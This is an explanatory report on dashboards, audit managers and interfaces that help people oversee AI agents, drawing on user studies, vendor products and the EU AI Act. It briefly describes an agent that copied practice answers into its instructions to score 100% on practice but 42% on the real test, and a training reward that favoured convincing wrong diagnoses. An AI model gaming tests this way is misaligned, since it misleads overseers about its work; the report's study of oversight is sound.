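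In a test with eight people, participants using AgentGUI took an average of 90 seconds to answer a question about a run, compared with 145 seconds on another dashboard, and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. The questions covered topics such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced. Participants read one run at a time, so the test does not show how many agents they could have supervised.

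The automated manager starts when the user asks for an audit, or at set intervals when an agent has stopped without a "solved" mark. It breaks the task into checkable criteria, collects evidence from the transcript and the agent's files, and judges each criterion. It then either marks the task as solved or tells the agent to read the audit report and continue.

Zhao and colleagues tested it on agents that had to produce 15 files from an invented patient's records. The agents used small models of four sizes, and the manager used a larger model from the same family, with 27 billion parameters (27B).

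| Agent's model | Tasks complete before the audit | Tasks complete after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 10% | 26% |
| 2B | 54% | 70% |
| 4B | 44% | 78% |
| 9B | 92% | 98% |

Each row covers 50 runs, and the audits used less than 1% of the tokens. The 4B model tended to write to file locations that its restricted environment blocked. The audit reported the missing files to the model, which probably explains the largest gain. The manager saved a person the work of opening the folder to find the problem.

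However, the scorer checked only whether the files existed, so a task could count as complete even if a file had the wrong patient data. The experiment also had no comparison group in which agents received only a message to check their work and continue, so some of the improvement may not have come from the manager's judgement. Because the manager audited only incomplete tasks, the results don't show how often it would have objected to good work.

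Such a check could have missed the problem in one of the user study's runs, because all the required files could have been in place. The agent had to write instructions that would help a model answer medical questions. It copied the practice answers into the instructions and scored 100% on the practice questions, but only 42% on the real test.

A manager model can also introduce new errors. If it marks a faulty task as solved, the overseer has less reason to open that task. If it flags a correct result as wrong, the agent may replace that result with an incorrect one. A manager from the same model family may miss the same errors as the agent.

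Suppose the retailer puts such a manager between the detector and the overseer, and it correctly dismisses 90% of the false alerts but also wrongly dismisses 20% of the real ones. About 10 false and 7 real alerts remain. Checking them takes 34 minutes instead of 218, but the number of faults that nobody sees rises from 1 a day to 2.8. The time saved is almost certainly worth the extra missed faults if each costs a €6 delivery fee, but it may not be if each costs a payment of several thousand euros. The overseer could spend 20 minutes of the saved time checking ten randomly chosen dismissals a day. She would find a wrongly dismissed fault about once a working week, which is enough to show over several months whether the manager is getting worse.

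## Dashboards for managers without technical training

An overseer checks individual refunds, but the manager responsible for the whole complaints department mostly sees totals. Software companies have begun to offer dashboards for people in her position. GitLab, whose platform companies use to store, test and release code, has an AI Governance Dashboard, which was in beta (a public test version) in October 2026. It covers agents that write code, and GitLab intends it for people who are accountable for agents' work and have to answer auditors' questions. GitHub, a competitor, has a similar product. Its *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) describes a central view where administrators at large customers can follow agent activity and audit logs.

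### Totals and session records

Three tiles at the top of GitLab's dashboard show the number of active agents, agent sessions and agent tool calls over the past 7 or 30 days. Each tile also shows the daily trend and the change from the previous period. Cards below list the agents in use, the projects with the most agent activity and the developers who use agents most.

The session records contain more detail. A manager can open a session run by one of GitLab's own agents and see the developer's prompt, the model that ran, the tools and MCP servers the agent used, and the project it changed. She can also download a copy that nobody can alter and give it to an auditor.

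Outside agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex run on developers' own machines, so someone has to run a setup command before their sessions reach the dashboard. For Cursor and Codex, a background job then sends the sessions every 30 minutes. If activity is spread evenly, GitLab receives each action an average of 15 minutes after it happens. That delay is short enough for a weekly review but far too long to stop an agent that is deleting files.

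An agent on a machine without this setup presumably doesn't appear on the dashboard. GitLab presents the dashboard as an answer to "shadow AI", meaning agent activity that nobody accountable can see in one place. But a developer who uses a forbidden tool has little reason to connect it, so a list without unapproved agents is weak evidence that nobody uses any.

### Who ran the agent and whether it was right

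Suppose a developer at the retailer asks an agent to add a late-parcel category to the intake agent's instructions. The complaints manager wants to know what happened and whether the change will prevent wrong refunds.

| Manager's question | What GitLab's dashboard offers |
|---|---|
| Who started the session, and when? | The session record |
| Which model and tools did the agent use? | The session record |
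| Which project did it change? | The session record |
| Has the company approved this agent? | A list of agents to compare with the company's own list |
| Why did the agent choose this wording? | The prompt and, where stored, the model's replies |
| Will the intake agent now file late parcels correctly? | Nothing |

The dashboard is good at showing who ran what and where. It records the person behind an agent, which the OpenTelemetry conventions don't call for. But the person who started a session isn't necessarily accountable for its result, so the retailer has to decide who is.

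The dashboard shows much less about whether a decision was sound and why the agent made it. GitLab's *Stream AI audit events to external destinations (Beta)* lists 11 types of event, including the start of a session, a model's response, a failed tool call and a message from the user, but none is a judgement of quality. The model's responses may include a reason for the wording, but it may not be the real one. To find out whether the new category works, someone has to send the intake agent complaints about late parcels and check what it does with them.

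Some of the answers in the table also depend on settings. According to *Audit AI events*, GitLab does not store session events by default. Some automated workflows keep only metadata, such as timing, model and tool names, without prompts or responses. By default, an agent's events list a service account as their author, which is a technical identity that belongs to no person. The name of the developer who started the session is in the event's details.

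Even simple totals can be misleading. The first beta of GitLab's AI Governance dashboard covered only GitLab's own agents and the past seven days, with outside agents planned for the next version. *Scope AI Governance dashboard filters to DAP for the limited beta* explains that, while preparing the beta, GitLab's developers noticed that the two cards listing active developers and projects ignored the filter for agent type. These cards covered all agents, while the tiles beside them counted only GitLab's. GitLab fixed this, but a manager could hardly have noticed it on the screen, because both sets of numbers looked reasonable.

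### A flowchart, a feedback panel and a judge

GitLab's dashboard leaves users to assess an agent's work themselves. XAgen, a research prototype, is meant to help with that assessment. Wang, Koh and colleagues designed it for people with different levels of AI knowledge who need to find and correct faults in multi-agent systems (*XAGEN*, 2025).

They first interviewed 12 people at one multinational organisation: seven developers, an engineering manager, two research scientists and two domain experts with limited AI expertise. One interviewee said that agents keep going even when "nothing went right". Another relied on marketing specialists to evaluate the agents' results by hand because the organisation had no automatic way. This is encouraging for the complaints manager, who may not understand a trace but knows what a correct refund looks like.

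XAgen turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools, and each box lights up when its step begins. Clicking a box opens its instructions, tool calls and output. A panel beside the flowchart lets the user comment on an output, edit an agent's instructions and run the system again.

After each task, an LLM judge receives the task description, the expected output, any user comments and the agent's final answer. It rates whether the answer is adequate with "yes", "no" or "unsure" and gives a short reason. XAgen scores these replies as 1, 0 and 0.5, respectively, and shows the average over past runs as a ring around the box.

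The ring can show the same average for two different situations. Five adequate answers and five inadequate ones average 0.5, which means the agent fails half the time. Ten answers the judge was unsure about also average 0.5, but then nobody knows how often the agent fails. Showing separate counts of adequate, inadequate and unsure answers would distinguish the two situations and take up little more space.

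For the €80 refund, the judge would probably answer "yes", because its instructions have no place for the customer's original message unless someone includes it in the task description. A comment from the complaints manager, such as "check the customer's own words first", could prompt the judge to answer "unsure" when those words are missing.

### Better ratings but no count of errors

Eight people from the same organisation, with widely varying experience of building AI systems, compared XAgen with raw logs plus AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard for developers. The two tasks were to improve a system that designed web pages and one that wrote a literature review with a summary table. Wang and colleagues had set up both systems to produce poor results, for example a page without its formatting. Each participant used both displays, in varying order.

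Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best, and several said the judge helped them see which agent was responsible. They used the feedback panel least and rated it least useful, partly because the 20-minute sessions left little time to revise the system repeatedly.

XAgen may have helped people locate failures more easily, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but their evidence is participants' ratings, and people can like a display that doesn't help them much. The study did not measure how many errors participants found, how long they took or whether their corrections worked, though the researchers plan to add such measures. In the Magentic-UI experiment described earlier, participants caught fewer wrong answers with the flowchart than with either of the other displays. The faults in the XAgen study, such as a web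 page with no formatting, were also fairly easy for anyone to see.

Some participants copied the judge's reasons into the agents' instructions. One of them found the judge's feedback "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying saves time and is probably harmless when the feedback is about a missing style sheet, but it is risky when the feedback doesn't fit the task. Suppose the judge rates the intake agent's summaries as too vague because they don't always name the type of damage. A manager pastes this into the instructions, the agent starts naming a type of damage even for late parcels, and the judge answers "yes". The ring improves while the refunds get worse, because the same model suggested the correction and assessed the result. Someone who knows the complaints has to check a few of the new summaries against the customers' messages.

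### The catch-22 and the limits of a system

XAgen's designers assumed that users want to see how a system works. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) asked 13 people at a large technology company what transparency in multi-agent systems should mean. Eight had technical roles, and five had non-technical ones such as product manager or designer.

The catch-22 in the title comes from one interviewee. Companies need transparency to trust a system enough to build it into their operations, but when deciding whether to adopt one, they mainly want proof that it works. They only start asking for transparency once they depend on the system or, as another interviewee observed, once something goes wrong.

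By that time it may be too late to record what happened. With GitLab's default setting, a manager who opens the dashboard after an incident won't find the session that caused it unless someone had already turned on storage or sent the events to another system. The retailer can avoid this problem by turning on record-keeping before the agents handle their first real complaint, even if nobody plans to read the records. Keeping them costs money and creates a store of customer data to protect, so a company still testing whether its agents are useful might reasonably keep them for only a few weeks.

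The interviewees also distinguished between what developers and users need. Developers want to see inside the system. One wanted to know what an agent knew each time it made a decision, because false information could enter at that point. Several interviewees thought a short account of the system's purpose, strengths and weaknesses would be more useful for users. One pointed out that products list what they can do but very rarely what they can't. Another said that users don't know a tool's limits.

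At the retailer, such a list could have prevented the wrong refund. Any complaints manager can understand the sentence "The intake agent can file complaints as damaged, wrong item or missing." She would know that many customers also complain about late parcels, and would immediately ask what happens to those complaints. Even a complete trace of the €80 refund would show her this gap only if she happened to open that case.

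These interviews are better evidence of what builders think than of what managers want. All 13 participants had built a multi-agent tool and had at least intermediate knowledge of generative AI, including those in non-technical roles. Naik and colleagues left out senior executives to keep high-level managerial concerns from dominating the answers. Much of what the study reports about users' needs is therefore second-hand. Two of its researchers also worked on the interviews with developers described earlier, so the studies are not independent.

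Naik and colleagues warn that different readers' needs can conflict. Details that help a developer may overwhelm a manager, and a simplified view may lack information an auditor requires. Separate views of the same records would meet these needs, provided the manager can open the details when a total looks odd.

### Unfamiliar words, dense text and setup

There is little direct evidence of how managers use these displays. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that most research on human oversight is theoretical or uses artificial checking tasks, and that studies of people overseeing AI in their real jobs have only begun. The evidence for the usability problems below therefore comes partly from interviews with technical staff and from the displays themselves.

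Vocabulary is the most obvious problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists token consumption, API call counts and latency histograms among the usual contents of a monitoring dashboard, and notes that such dashboards are for operators, not end users. Technical terms appear even when the agent does ordinary office work. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) shows the activity log of an agent that writes group emails and asks for approval before sending them. One entry reads "process_what resolved action: approval", and another says that a "hitl flow" (human in the loop) has finished. Read with the entries around them, these lines mean that the agent is waiting for the person who started the email to approve it. The newest entry is at the top, so a reader also has to start at the bottom to follow events in order.

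A plain word on a dashboard can be just as misleading as the technical one it replaces. A manager may read "completed" as "done correctly", when it only means that the program reached its end. The label "Finished, nobody has checked the result" is longer but harder to misunderstand.

Dense text is a problem even for readers who know the vocabulary. Several participants in the XAgen study complained that the flowchart still led to long blocks of text. An interviewee in Naik and colleagues' study said that agents "talk a lot", which makes it hard to follow what is going on. Wang and colleagues suggest marking the faulty area on a picture of the web page so the user doesn't have to read a description of it. A dashboard for refunds could similarly show three short fields: what the customer wrote, what the agents concluded and how much they refunded.

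Setup is likely to keep many managers from seeing anything useful. All 12 of Wang and colleagues' interviewees described a steep learning curve, and one estimated that installing the tools and learning to use them would take a week. A developer said he had to add print statements to the code to see what the agents were doing. Some companies also require legal approval before staff may use a commercial monitoring tool, because it handles user data.

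GitLab's dashboard takes less work to set up, but someone still has to grant access rights and run commands in a terminal. A company that runs its own gateway, the server that passes requests to the models, also has to change a setting there, or the dashboard records no events. A manager can't do this herself and may not know that it hasn't been done, because the screen is empty both when the agents did nothing and when nobody connected them. The dashboard should therefore show when it last received data from each source, for example "Codex: last report 40 minutes ago" or "never connected".

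### Counts mistaken for quality

A rise in tool calls can mean that agents are doing more work, or that they are repeating steps that failed. Suppose one agent corrects a fault with 10 tool calls, and another needs 60 because its first five attempts fail. The second agent adds six times as many calls to the dashboard's total, although both produce the same correction. A manager who has to justify the agents' cost may read the higher number as higher productivity.

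One of Wang and colleagues' interviewees wanted to compare activity figures, such as the number of steps and tools used, with real outcomes. Others said they had no reliable measure of quality and depended on experts' judgement. Scores don't necessarily solve this. Collibra's *AI Command Center Agents dashboard*, the manual for a data-governance product, describes a chart of how agents are distributed by "AI Trust Score" and warns that users with different viewing rights may see different numbers. Two managers could therefore discuss the same chart without realising that their versions covered different agents.

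A better design shows what evidence supports a number. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Project Progress Desk*, describe a display for people who run many coding agents at once. Each project has a checklist in which every item has a weight, and the bar shows

progress = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ,

where w is an item's share of the project and f is the part of the item that is done. In one example, test runs make up 30% of a project. When an agent reports six more of the 30 runs, the bar rises by 30 × 6/30 = 6 points, from 58.4% to 64.4%.

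An agent has to back each result with a "receipt" that lists the supporting files. The program checks that the files exist in the project and haven't changed since, and that the result belongs to an item on the checklist. The bar is dark where receipts support it and lighter where it shows only an agent's earlier estimate. Before the new runs, 47 points came from receipts and 11.4 from an estimate.

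A real project from Ye and colleagues shows why the weights matter. An agent-built hardware component had passed all 30 of its checks, but the project stood at 25% because nobody had finished connecting the parts and a storage fault blocked the quality tests. A tile that read "30 of 30 checks passed" would have made the work look almost finished.

About 30 members of the researchers' laboratory use the display, but the researchers have not yet compared it with an ordinary project table. The display also relies on what the agents themselves write, a weakness that would matter to a manager. One agent writes the checklist and its weights, and other agents write the receipts. An unchanged file proves that an agent didn't alter its evidence later, but the result in it can still be wrong.

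The retailer could use the same two shades for refunds, dark for those a person has checked against the customer's message and light for the rest. If staff check a random 50 of 1,000 refunds and find two wrong, the best estimate is that 4% of all refunds, or 40, are wrong. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. Even so, this rough estimate is a better measure of quality than an exact count of 1,000 completed payments.

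### Summaries that hide errors

Clear language can make a wrong result easier to accept. The manager can read "Damage claim approved, €80 paid" in two seconds, but it leaves out the customer's own words, which would reveal the mistake.

Averages also hide which runs failed and how serious the failures were. If the ring in XAgen shows 95% over 20 runs, one run has probably failed, or the judge was unsure about two. The manager needs to know which ones, because one failure might be a badly formatted letter and another a payment of several thousand euros. A list of the failed runs, sorted by the amount of money involved, would be more useful to her than the average alone.

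A summary is safer when its reader can check the evidence behind it, which is possible only if the system records that evidence. If a GitLab workflow keeps only metadata, a manager who opens the session will find no prompts or responses. She would see only figures for that session, such as a four-minute run time and two tool calls.

### Asking a chatbot about a chart

A dashboard can include a chatbot to explain charts that are hard to understand. In the prototype by Cheng and colleagues, selecting a chart opens a chat window in which a language model writes a report on the trends. The user can then ask about "root causes", risks and ways to improve the work. Cheng and colleagues say this can deepen understanding, but they report no test with users.

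A developer in the XAgen interviews wanted to tell a program which part of the code he suspected and have it search the logs. There is some evidence that assistants help less experienced users. *MUSE* (2026) describes an assistant for data-analysis agents that reorganises their traces into several levels and answers questions about them. Many participants in its six-task test were not professional developers, and the results suggest that MUSE made people faster, more confident and more trusting. However, MUSE's warnings follow preset rules and can miss errors those rules don't cover, so the extra trust may not always be justified.

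A chart summarises records, and an assistant that explains the chart adds a guess about what caused the pattern. Suppose the retailer's agents settle 100 complaints a month, every parcel is worth €80, and the average refund rises from €20.80 in September to €28.20 in October.

| Month | What customers reported | How the intake agent filed it | Average refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 80 late, 20 damaged | 80 late, 20 damaged | €20.80 |
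| October, if more parcels broke | 70 late, 30 damaged | 70 late, 30 damaged | €28.20 |
| October, if the agent misfiled ten | 80 late, 20 damaged | 70 late, 30 damaged | €28.20 |

The two possible Octobers produce the same chart, even if it breaks complaints down by category, so an assistant with access only to the dashboard's data can't tell them apart. It may still write that damage in transit has increased and recommend better packaging, because transit damage is the usual reason for more damage claims. The manager might follow this sensible-sounding advice and spend money on boxes while the agent continues to misfile complaints.

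The manager is also likely to find the explanation convincing. Karny and colleagues cite research in which text explanations increased people's trust in a model, even when the explanations were unfaithful. The effect depended more on presentation than on correctness. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a chat window can hide how much a model's answers vary. The manager sees one explanation, but she might get another if she asked again in a new window. Asking three times is an easy way to find out that an answer is uncertain, though three identical answers can all be wrong.

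The assistant is more useful for finding records than for explaining them. A manager can ask it to "Show me all refunds over €50 where the customer used the word 'late'" and check the results by opening them. For this, the retailer would have to give the assistant access to customers' messages, which carries privacy risks. When the manager asks for a cause, the assistant should give at least two possible ones and name the records that would distinguish between them.

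In the October example, those records are the 30 complaints filed as damaged. If more parcels broke, all 30 messages will report damage, but if the agent misfiled ten complaints, ten of the messages will mention only a delay. A manager can check this without technical training by reading ten messages chosen at random. If ten were misfiled, the chance of missing all of them is less than 1%.

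## Frontline staff as overseers

A manager may read ten customer messages once to settle a question, but an employee at the complaints desk would have to read such messages every week alongside her other work, and most would show nothing wrong. Hour-long experiments can't show how people experience months of this work. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight people who did this work for three months.

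### Three months of reading a chatbot's conversations

The eight tutors taught a statistics course at a German university and were all advanced students in computer science or a related subject. The course's 159 students worked through exercises with an AI learning assistant, which was a single chatbot, not a multi-agent system. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week, look for undesirable behaviour by the assistant and write down how it should have behaved. Over 12 weeks, that comes to at least 480 conversations. Faas and colleagues counted 2,493 interactions, so if each was one conversation, the tutors had to read about a fifth of them.

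One researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings. The tutors filled in four questionnaires and discussed the task in two workshops, after weeks 6 and 12. The questions covered five features of good work: whether it is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, lets people make their own decisions, connects them with others, and has a tolerable workload.

For the first two months, the tutors' comments had no effect on the assistant, because the lecturer wanted to know how good the comments were before exposing students to changes. In week 9, the researchers added five functions to the tutors' screen. They also used the comments, for the first and only time, to revise the assistant's standing instructions. They mainly told it to keep its explanations of context short and give away less in its hints.

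| Change in week 9 | What tutors could do | How it worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Choose conversations by overall length or average message length | Seven tutors valued the control |
| Save for later | Set a conversation aside | One tutor used it to collect cases to discuss with colleagues |
| Peer sharing | Post a conversation with a comment for the other tutors | Gave tutors "a sense of community" |
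| Feedback inbox | Read comments on their own feedback | Useful, but too infrequent |
| Messages to students | Write to a student, who could not reply | Helped some tutors respond to specific problems; one used it to send corrections meant for the assistant |
| Revised instructions | See the assistant respond to their comments | Tutors wanted such changes continuously |

The workload stayed manageable, but the tutors rated it somewhat less tolerable as the semester went on. One complained that the task was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". Faas and colleagues conclude that the tutors judged the load mainly by whether it seemed worth the effort, although the tutors' own courses also became more demanding late in the semester. Autonomy was never a serious problem, since the tutors could decide when to read and what to look for. They mainly wanted quicker ways to respond, such as a thumbs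 up for an unremarkable conversation.

The tutors found it harder to see the point of the work. In the first workshop they called it boring and tedious, and in the weekly meetings they mentioned it less and less. They enjoyed it when they learned something or expected a comment to make a difference. By week 12 they understood better that the purpose was to improve the assistant for future students, but they still couldn't tell whether their comments achieved this.

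With practice alone, between weeks 5 and 9, only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery in the questionnaires. After the new functions and instructions were introduced, mastery ratings rose for all but one tutor. Because both changes came at once and the tutors used them for only about three weeks, it is unclear which one helped or whether the effect would last. Ratings of connection with other people mostly stayed the same or fell, even though the tutors praised peer sharing. The sharing may have made them more aware of how little contact the task offered.

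The study measured how the tutors felt about the work, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught. A bored overseer probably catches fewer, but a more interesting task doesn't necessarily produce better checks. The popular filter could even make them worse. If the complaints desk had one, an employee might choose long, unusual complaints and skip a two-line message about a late parcel, like the one behind the €80 refund. Her error count would also be a poor measure of errors in refunds generally, because she chose the cases herself. The retailer could assign her some random cases and let her choose the rest.

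### Problems that a better screen leaves in place

An interface can show staff what their corrections changed only if those corrections affect the system. For most of the semester, the tutors' comments went into a file that didn't influence the assistant, so no redesign of the screen could have shown the tutors any effect. At the retailer, someone would have to turn the employees' corrections into new instructions for the agents, test those instructions and report back. The dashboard could then show an employee that her comment led to a category for late parcels and that 30 complaints have since gone into it.

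The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One noticed that he had treated something as a problem in one conversation and taken the opposite view in another. Whether a hint gives away too much depends on what the course is meant to teach, and the teaching team has to decide that. Faas and colleagues argue that if nobody does, whoever happens to be reading the conversation will make the choice. An interface can show where tutors disagree and give them a place to discuss it.

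The complaints desk would have the same problem with a parcel that arrives late in a dented box with its contents intact. One employee may think a full refund is correct and another may disagree. Until the retailer sets a rule, the dashboard can't count either decision as an error. Even to revise the agents' instructions by majority vote, the retailer would first have to decide that a majority should settle such questions.

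Oversight by staff can also conflict with the privacy of the people whose messages they read. The tutors wanted more contact with students, but more contact makes individual students more visible to them. In the study, no names were attached to the conversations, and students knew that tutors would review the conversations and could opt out of having their data used. A customer with a complaint usually has to give a name and an address, so the retailer would have to decide which of these details an employee needs to judge a refund.

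### When staff answer to the system

The AI system that the tutors checked had no power over them, but in other workplaces staff have to defend or follow the system's decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who regularly worked with such systems: six doctors, five bank employees and five people whose work involved scheduling, recruitment or similar management tasks. The participants demonstrated the systems at their workplaces. The interviews took place in 2024 or earlier, and most of the systems were specialised programs for tasks such as reading scans or approving loans, not language-model agents. Responsibility could still be divided in much the same way with newer technology.

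| Role of the AI | Who decides | Who has to justify the decision | What staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant to a doctor | The doctor | The doctor | Warnings about when the system is unreliable, and the alternatives it considered |
| Arbiter of a loan application | The system | The bank employee who meets the customer | Reasons she can pass on, and a way to add missing facts |
| Manager of shifts or workstations | In practice, the system | The worker who departs from its plan | The criteria for assignments, and patterns over time |

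The doctors came closest to the ideal overseer, since they made the final decision and expected to overrule the system at times. A radiologist wanted the system to warn him when poor scan quality limited its ability to find a bleed. He also pointed out that experts and trainees saw the same display, although an expert may need only a brief signal and a trainee a full explanation. According to Lee and colleagues, Ehsan and colleagues studied AI in radiation oncology for a year and warned that such systems can improve immediate performance while weakening expertise over time.

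The bank employees were in a similar position to a complaints desk. One described two customers in very similar situations. The system approved one and rejected the other, and he could only tell the rejected customer that he was sorry and didn't know why. Others recalled customers who went bankrupt after medical emergencies or natural disasters, but the system offered little opportunity to consider these circumstances. Lee and colleagues call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, in which a worker has to answer for a decision that someone or something else made. A dashboard that shows the complaints desk the policy agent's reason for a refund would not remove the asymmetry if the employee couldn't change the amount.

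In the workplaces where the AI acted as a manager, human managers saw the whole workflow and worried that one worker who ignored the plan would disrupt everyone else's work. Workers saw mainly their own assignments. A crew member at a chain wondered why the same colleague was "always, always at the bar" and suspected that the system was rewarding speed, but he had no way to find out. Both views can be accurate, so showing workers the managers' view of the workflow would answer only part of their complaint.

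### Why single decisions hide a pattern

Most of the displays in earlier sections help a reader examine one run at a time. The crew member's question was about many decisions. To see the difference, imagine that the retailer adds an agent that distributes complaints among three employees. A difficult complaint takes any of them 30 minutes and a routine one takes 10. This is one month's work:

| Employee | Difficult complaints | Routine complaints | Total time | Average time per complaint |
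|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 40 | 1,600 minutes | 20.0 minutes |
| Ben | 12 | 124 | 1,600 minutes | 11.8 minutes |
| Carla | 8 | 136 | 1,600 minutes | 11.1 minutes |

If Anna opens one of her assignments, she may read that she received it because she has the most experience with difficult complaints. The reason is sensible, true and the same in all 40 cases. But none of the explanations shows that she received two thirds of the difficult complaints, or that each one adds to the experience that leads the agent to assign her the next.

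To contest this, Anna needs the table, the criteria behind the assignments and someone with the authority to change them. She may also need to talk to Ben and Carla, since a fairer distribution would give them more of the difficult complaints. Lee and colleagues found that AI-directed work can remove the opportunities for such conversations. The same crew member missed talking to managers and other workers, which now happened much less. A chart for staff can therefore only partly replace a regular meeting about how the agent divides the work.

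### Oversight that turns into surveillance

The same data can be used against Anna. A manager who sees only the last column will conclude that she is by far the slowest, although all three work at the same speed. A dashboard built to check agents has to record who reviewed each case, when they opened it, how long they took and whether they agreed with the agent. A company needs some of this information to find out whether people approve refunds without reading them, but it can also use it to rank employees.

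In interviews by Lee and colleagues, two crew members described a simple version of this. Someone came in to check whether staff were following the scheduling system and, according to one of them, nagged because the system showed that they weren't. The staff complied for a while, then went back to working their own way. The display recorded deviations from the plan, but such a record doesn't show whether a worker is ignoring a good plan or correcting a bad one.

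This becomes a safety problem when staff are supposed to overrule the AI. Suppose an employee reviews 50 refunds and correctly stops two. She agrees with the agents 96% of the time, while a colleague who approves all 50 without reading them agrees 100% of the time and finishes sooner. A manager who rewards agreement or speed gives the careful employee a reason to stop being careful.

The retailer can reduce the risk by recording why an employee overruled an agent and whether the employee was right, and by letting employees see the data about themselves. It could also keep review times out of performance assessments. That would make it harder to identify someone who never reads the cases, but a second person can do so by checking a few of that employee's approvals.

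### Good ratings for wrong explanations

Companies often judge an explanation display by asking staff whether they find it helpful. In *OpsAgent*, Luo, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked engineers at the computer maker Lenovo who respond when part of a large software system fails. OpsAgent is a multi-agent system that helps them find the cause. One agent determines when the trouble began, another what kind of failure it is, and a third which component is at fault. The agents comment on each other's answers and revise their own, and an orchestrator compiles a report with the diagnosis, the evidence and the reasoning.

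OpsAgent handled 10,492 incidents in 53 days. Three of the engineers who used it rated its reports on 150 randomly chosen incidents, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 4.6 for consistency, 4.3 for clarity, 4.7 for relevance and 4.0 for rationality. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reports are easy to interpret. The engineers evidently liked them, but the ratings don't show whether they noticed when a report was wrong.

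About 84% of all diagnoses were correct, so a typical sample of 150 contains about 126 correct reports and 24 wrong ones. Luo and colleagues did not publish separate ratings for the two groups. The average of 4.0 for rationality is compatible with very different results:

| What the engineers might have done | Average for 126 correct reports | Average for 24 wrong reports | Average for all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
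| Recognised every wrong report | 4.57 | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Seen no difference | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.0 |
| Found the wrong reports more convincing | 3.81 | 5.00 | 4.0 |

The relevance score leaves less room for wrong reports to have been rated low. Even if every correct report received a 5, the wrong ones must have averaged about 3 to produce an overall 4.7. A report can discuss the right incident clearly and consistently and still blame the wrong component, so the engineers' ratings weren't necessarily mistaken. But such ratings mostly measure qualities that a wrong explanation can also have.

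OpsAgent's training may also have raised the ratings. Its agents learned from a reward that combined accuracy with a larger model's marks for consistency, clarity, relevance and rationality, the same four qualities that the engineers later rated. The training therefore favoured correct diagnoses, but it also rewarded wrong ones that read well. A correct diagnosis earned 5 points for accuracy and a wrong one earned 0, so if both parts of the reward counted equally, a wrong diagnosis with perfect marks for those qualities would still have earned 2.5 out of 5.

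At Lenovo, the repair tested the diagnosis regardless of what anyone thought of the report. If clearing a full disk restored the service, the diagnosis was probably right. If the repair failed, the agents analysed the incident again. The number of wrong reports the engineers rejected before trying the repair would better measure the explanations, but the study doesn't give it. The retailer has no comparable check, because an €80 payment goes through whether or not the customer was owed the money.

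The overall accuracy of 84% is also a poor guide to whether a particular report is correct. About 70% of the incidents were routine, such as a full disk, and OpsAgent diagnosed 97% of these correctly. It diagnosed only 54% of the rest correctly, even with up to three rounds of renewed analysis. An engineer who has seen weeks of correct routine reports may also trust a report on a difficult incident, although nearly half of those are wrong. The dashboard could help by showing, next to each diagnosis, how often OpsAgent has been right about similar incidents.

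### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, will limit employers' choices about how staff oversee AI. It sets rules for logs and human oversight of "high-risk" systems. It distinguishes between providers, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, and deployers, who use it. A retailer that builds its own agents may have the duties of both.

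These duties don't apply yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The date for stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that EU product-safety law already covers, the new date is 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) also lists critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the stand-alone fields, and notes that not every AI system in these fields is high-risk.

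An agent that distributes work according to employees' past performance is probably high-risk because it affects their employment, while one that approves refunds for parcels probably is not. The retailer could therefore have stricter duties for the agent that assigns complaints to Anna than for the three agents that overpaid a customer by €74. The tutors' chatbot is a borderline case. Faas and colleagues note that the Act may require oversight when AI is involved in grading or assessing students, whereas their assistant helped with exercises.

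Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires that high-risk systems can record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system is on the market, and let deployers monitor its operation, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*. The Act doesn't specify which data this requires, as appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out. To identify risks and substantial modifications properly, a provider would have to record the text of messages, which default settings usually leave out.

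The European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things a system must enable its overseers to do, and a dashboard can help with all of them.

| Overseers must be able to | What a dashboard can supply | What has to come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Activity, alerts and a plain list of limits | Tests that reveal those limits, and checks for errors that look normal |
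| Remain aware that they may rely on it too much | A field for the overseer's own decision before she sees the agent's | Time to use it |
| Interpret its output correctly | Original inputs, definitions of scores and accuracy in similar cases | Knowledge of the subject, and tests of whether the stated reasons are the real ones |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Buttons, and space to give a reason | Authority, and a way to undo the action |
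| Intervene or stop it in a safe state | A stop button | A pause before irreversible steps, and a decision on what counts as safe |

The second ability is the hardest to verify, because a person can know about overreliance and still accept a wrong answer. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) criticises the Act for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of overreliance. A warning at the top of the screen might satisfy a literal reading of the rule, but it would do little to help an employee who has to approve 200 cases in a morning.

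A stop button is more complicated with several agents than with one. If an employee stops only the policy agent, the payment agent may still pay the refunds already in its queue. If she stops all three agents at once, a payment may have left the account without being recorded in the customer's file, and the agents could pay it again after a restart. The retailer would have to define a safe state for the whole system, for instance one in which no new payment starts and every payment already under way is recorded.

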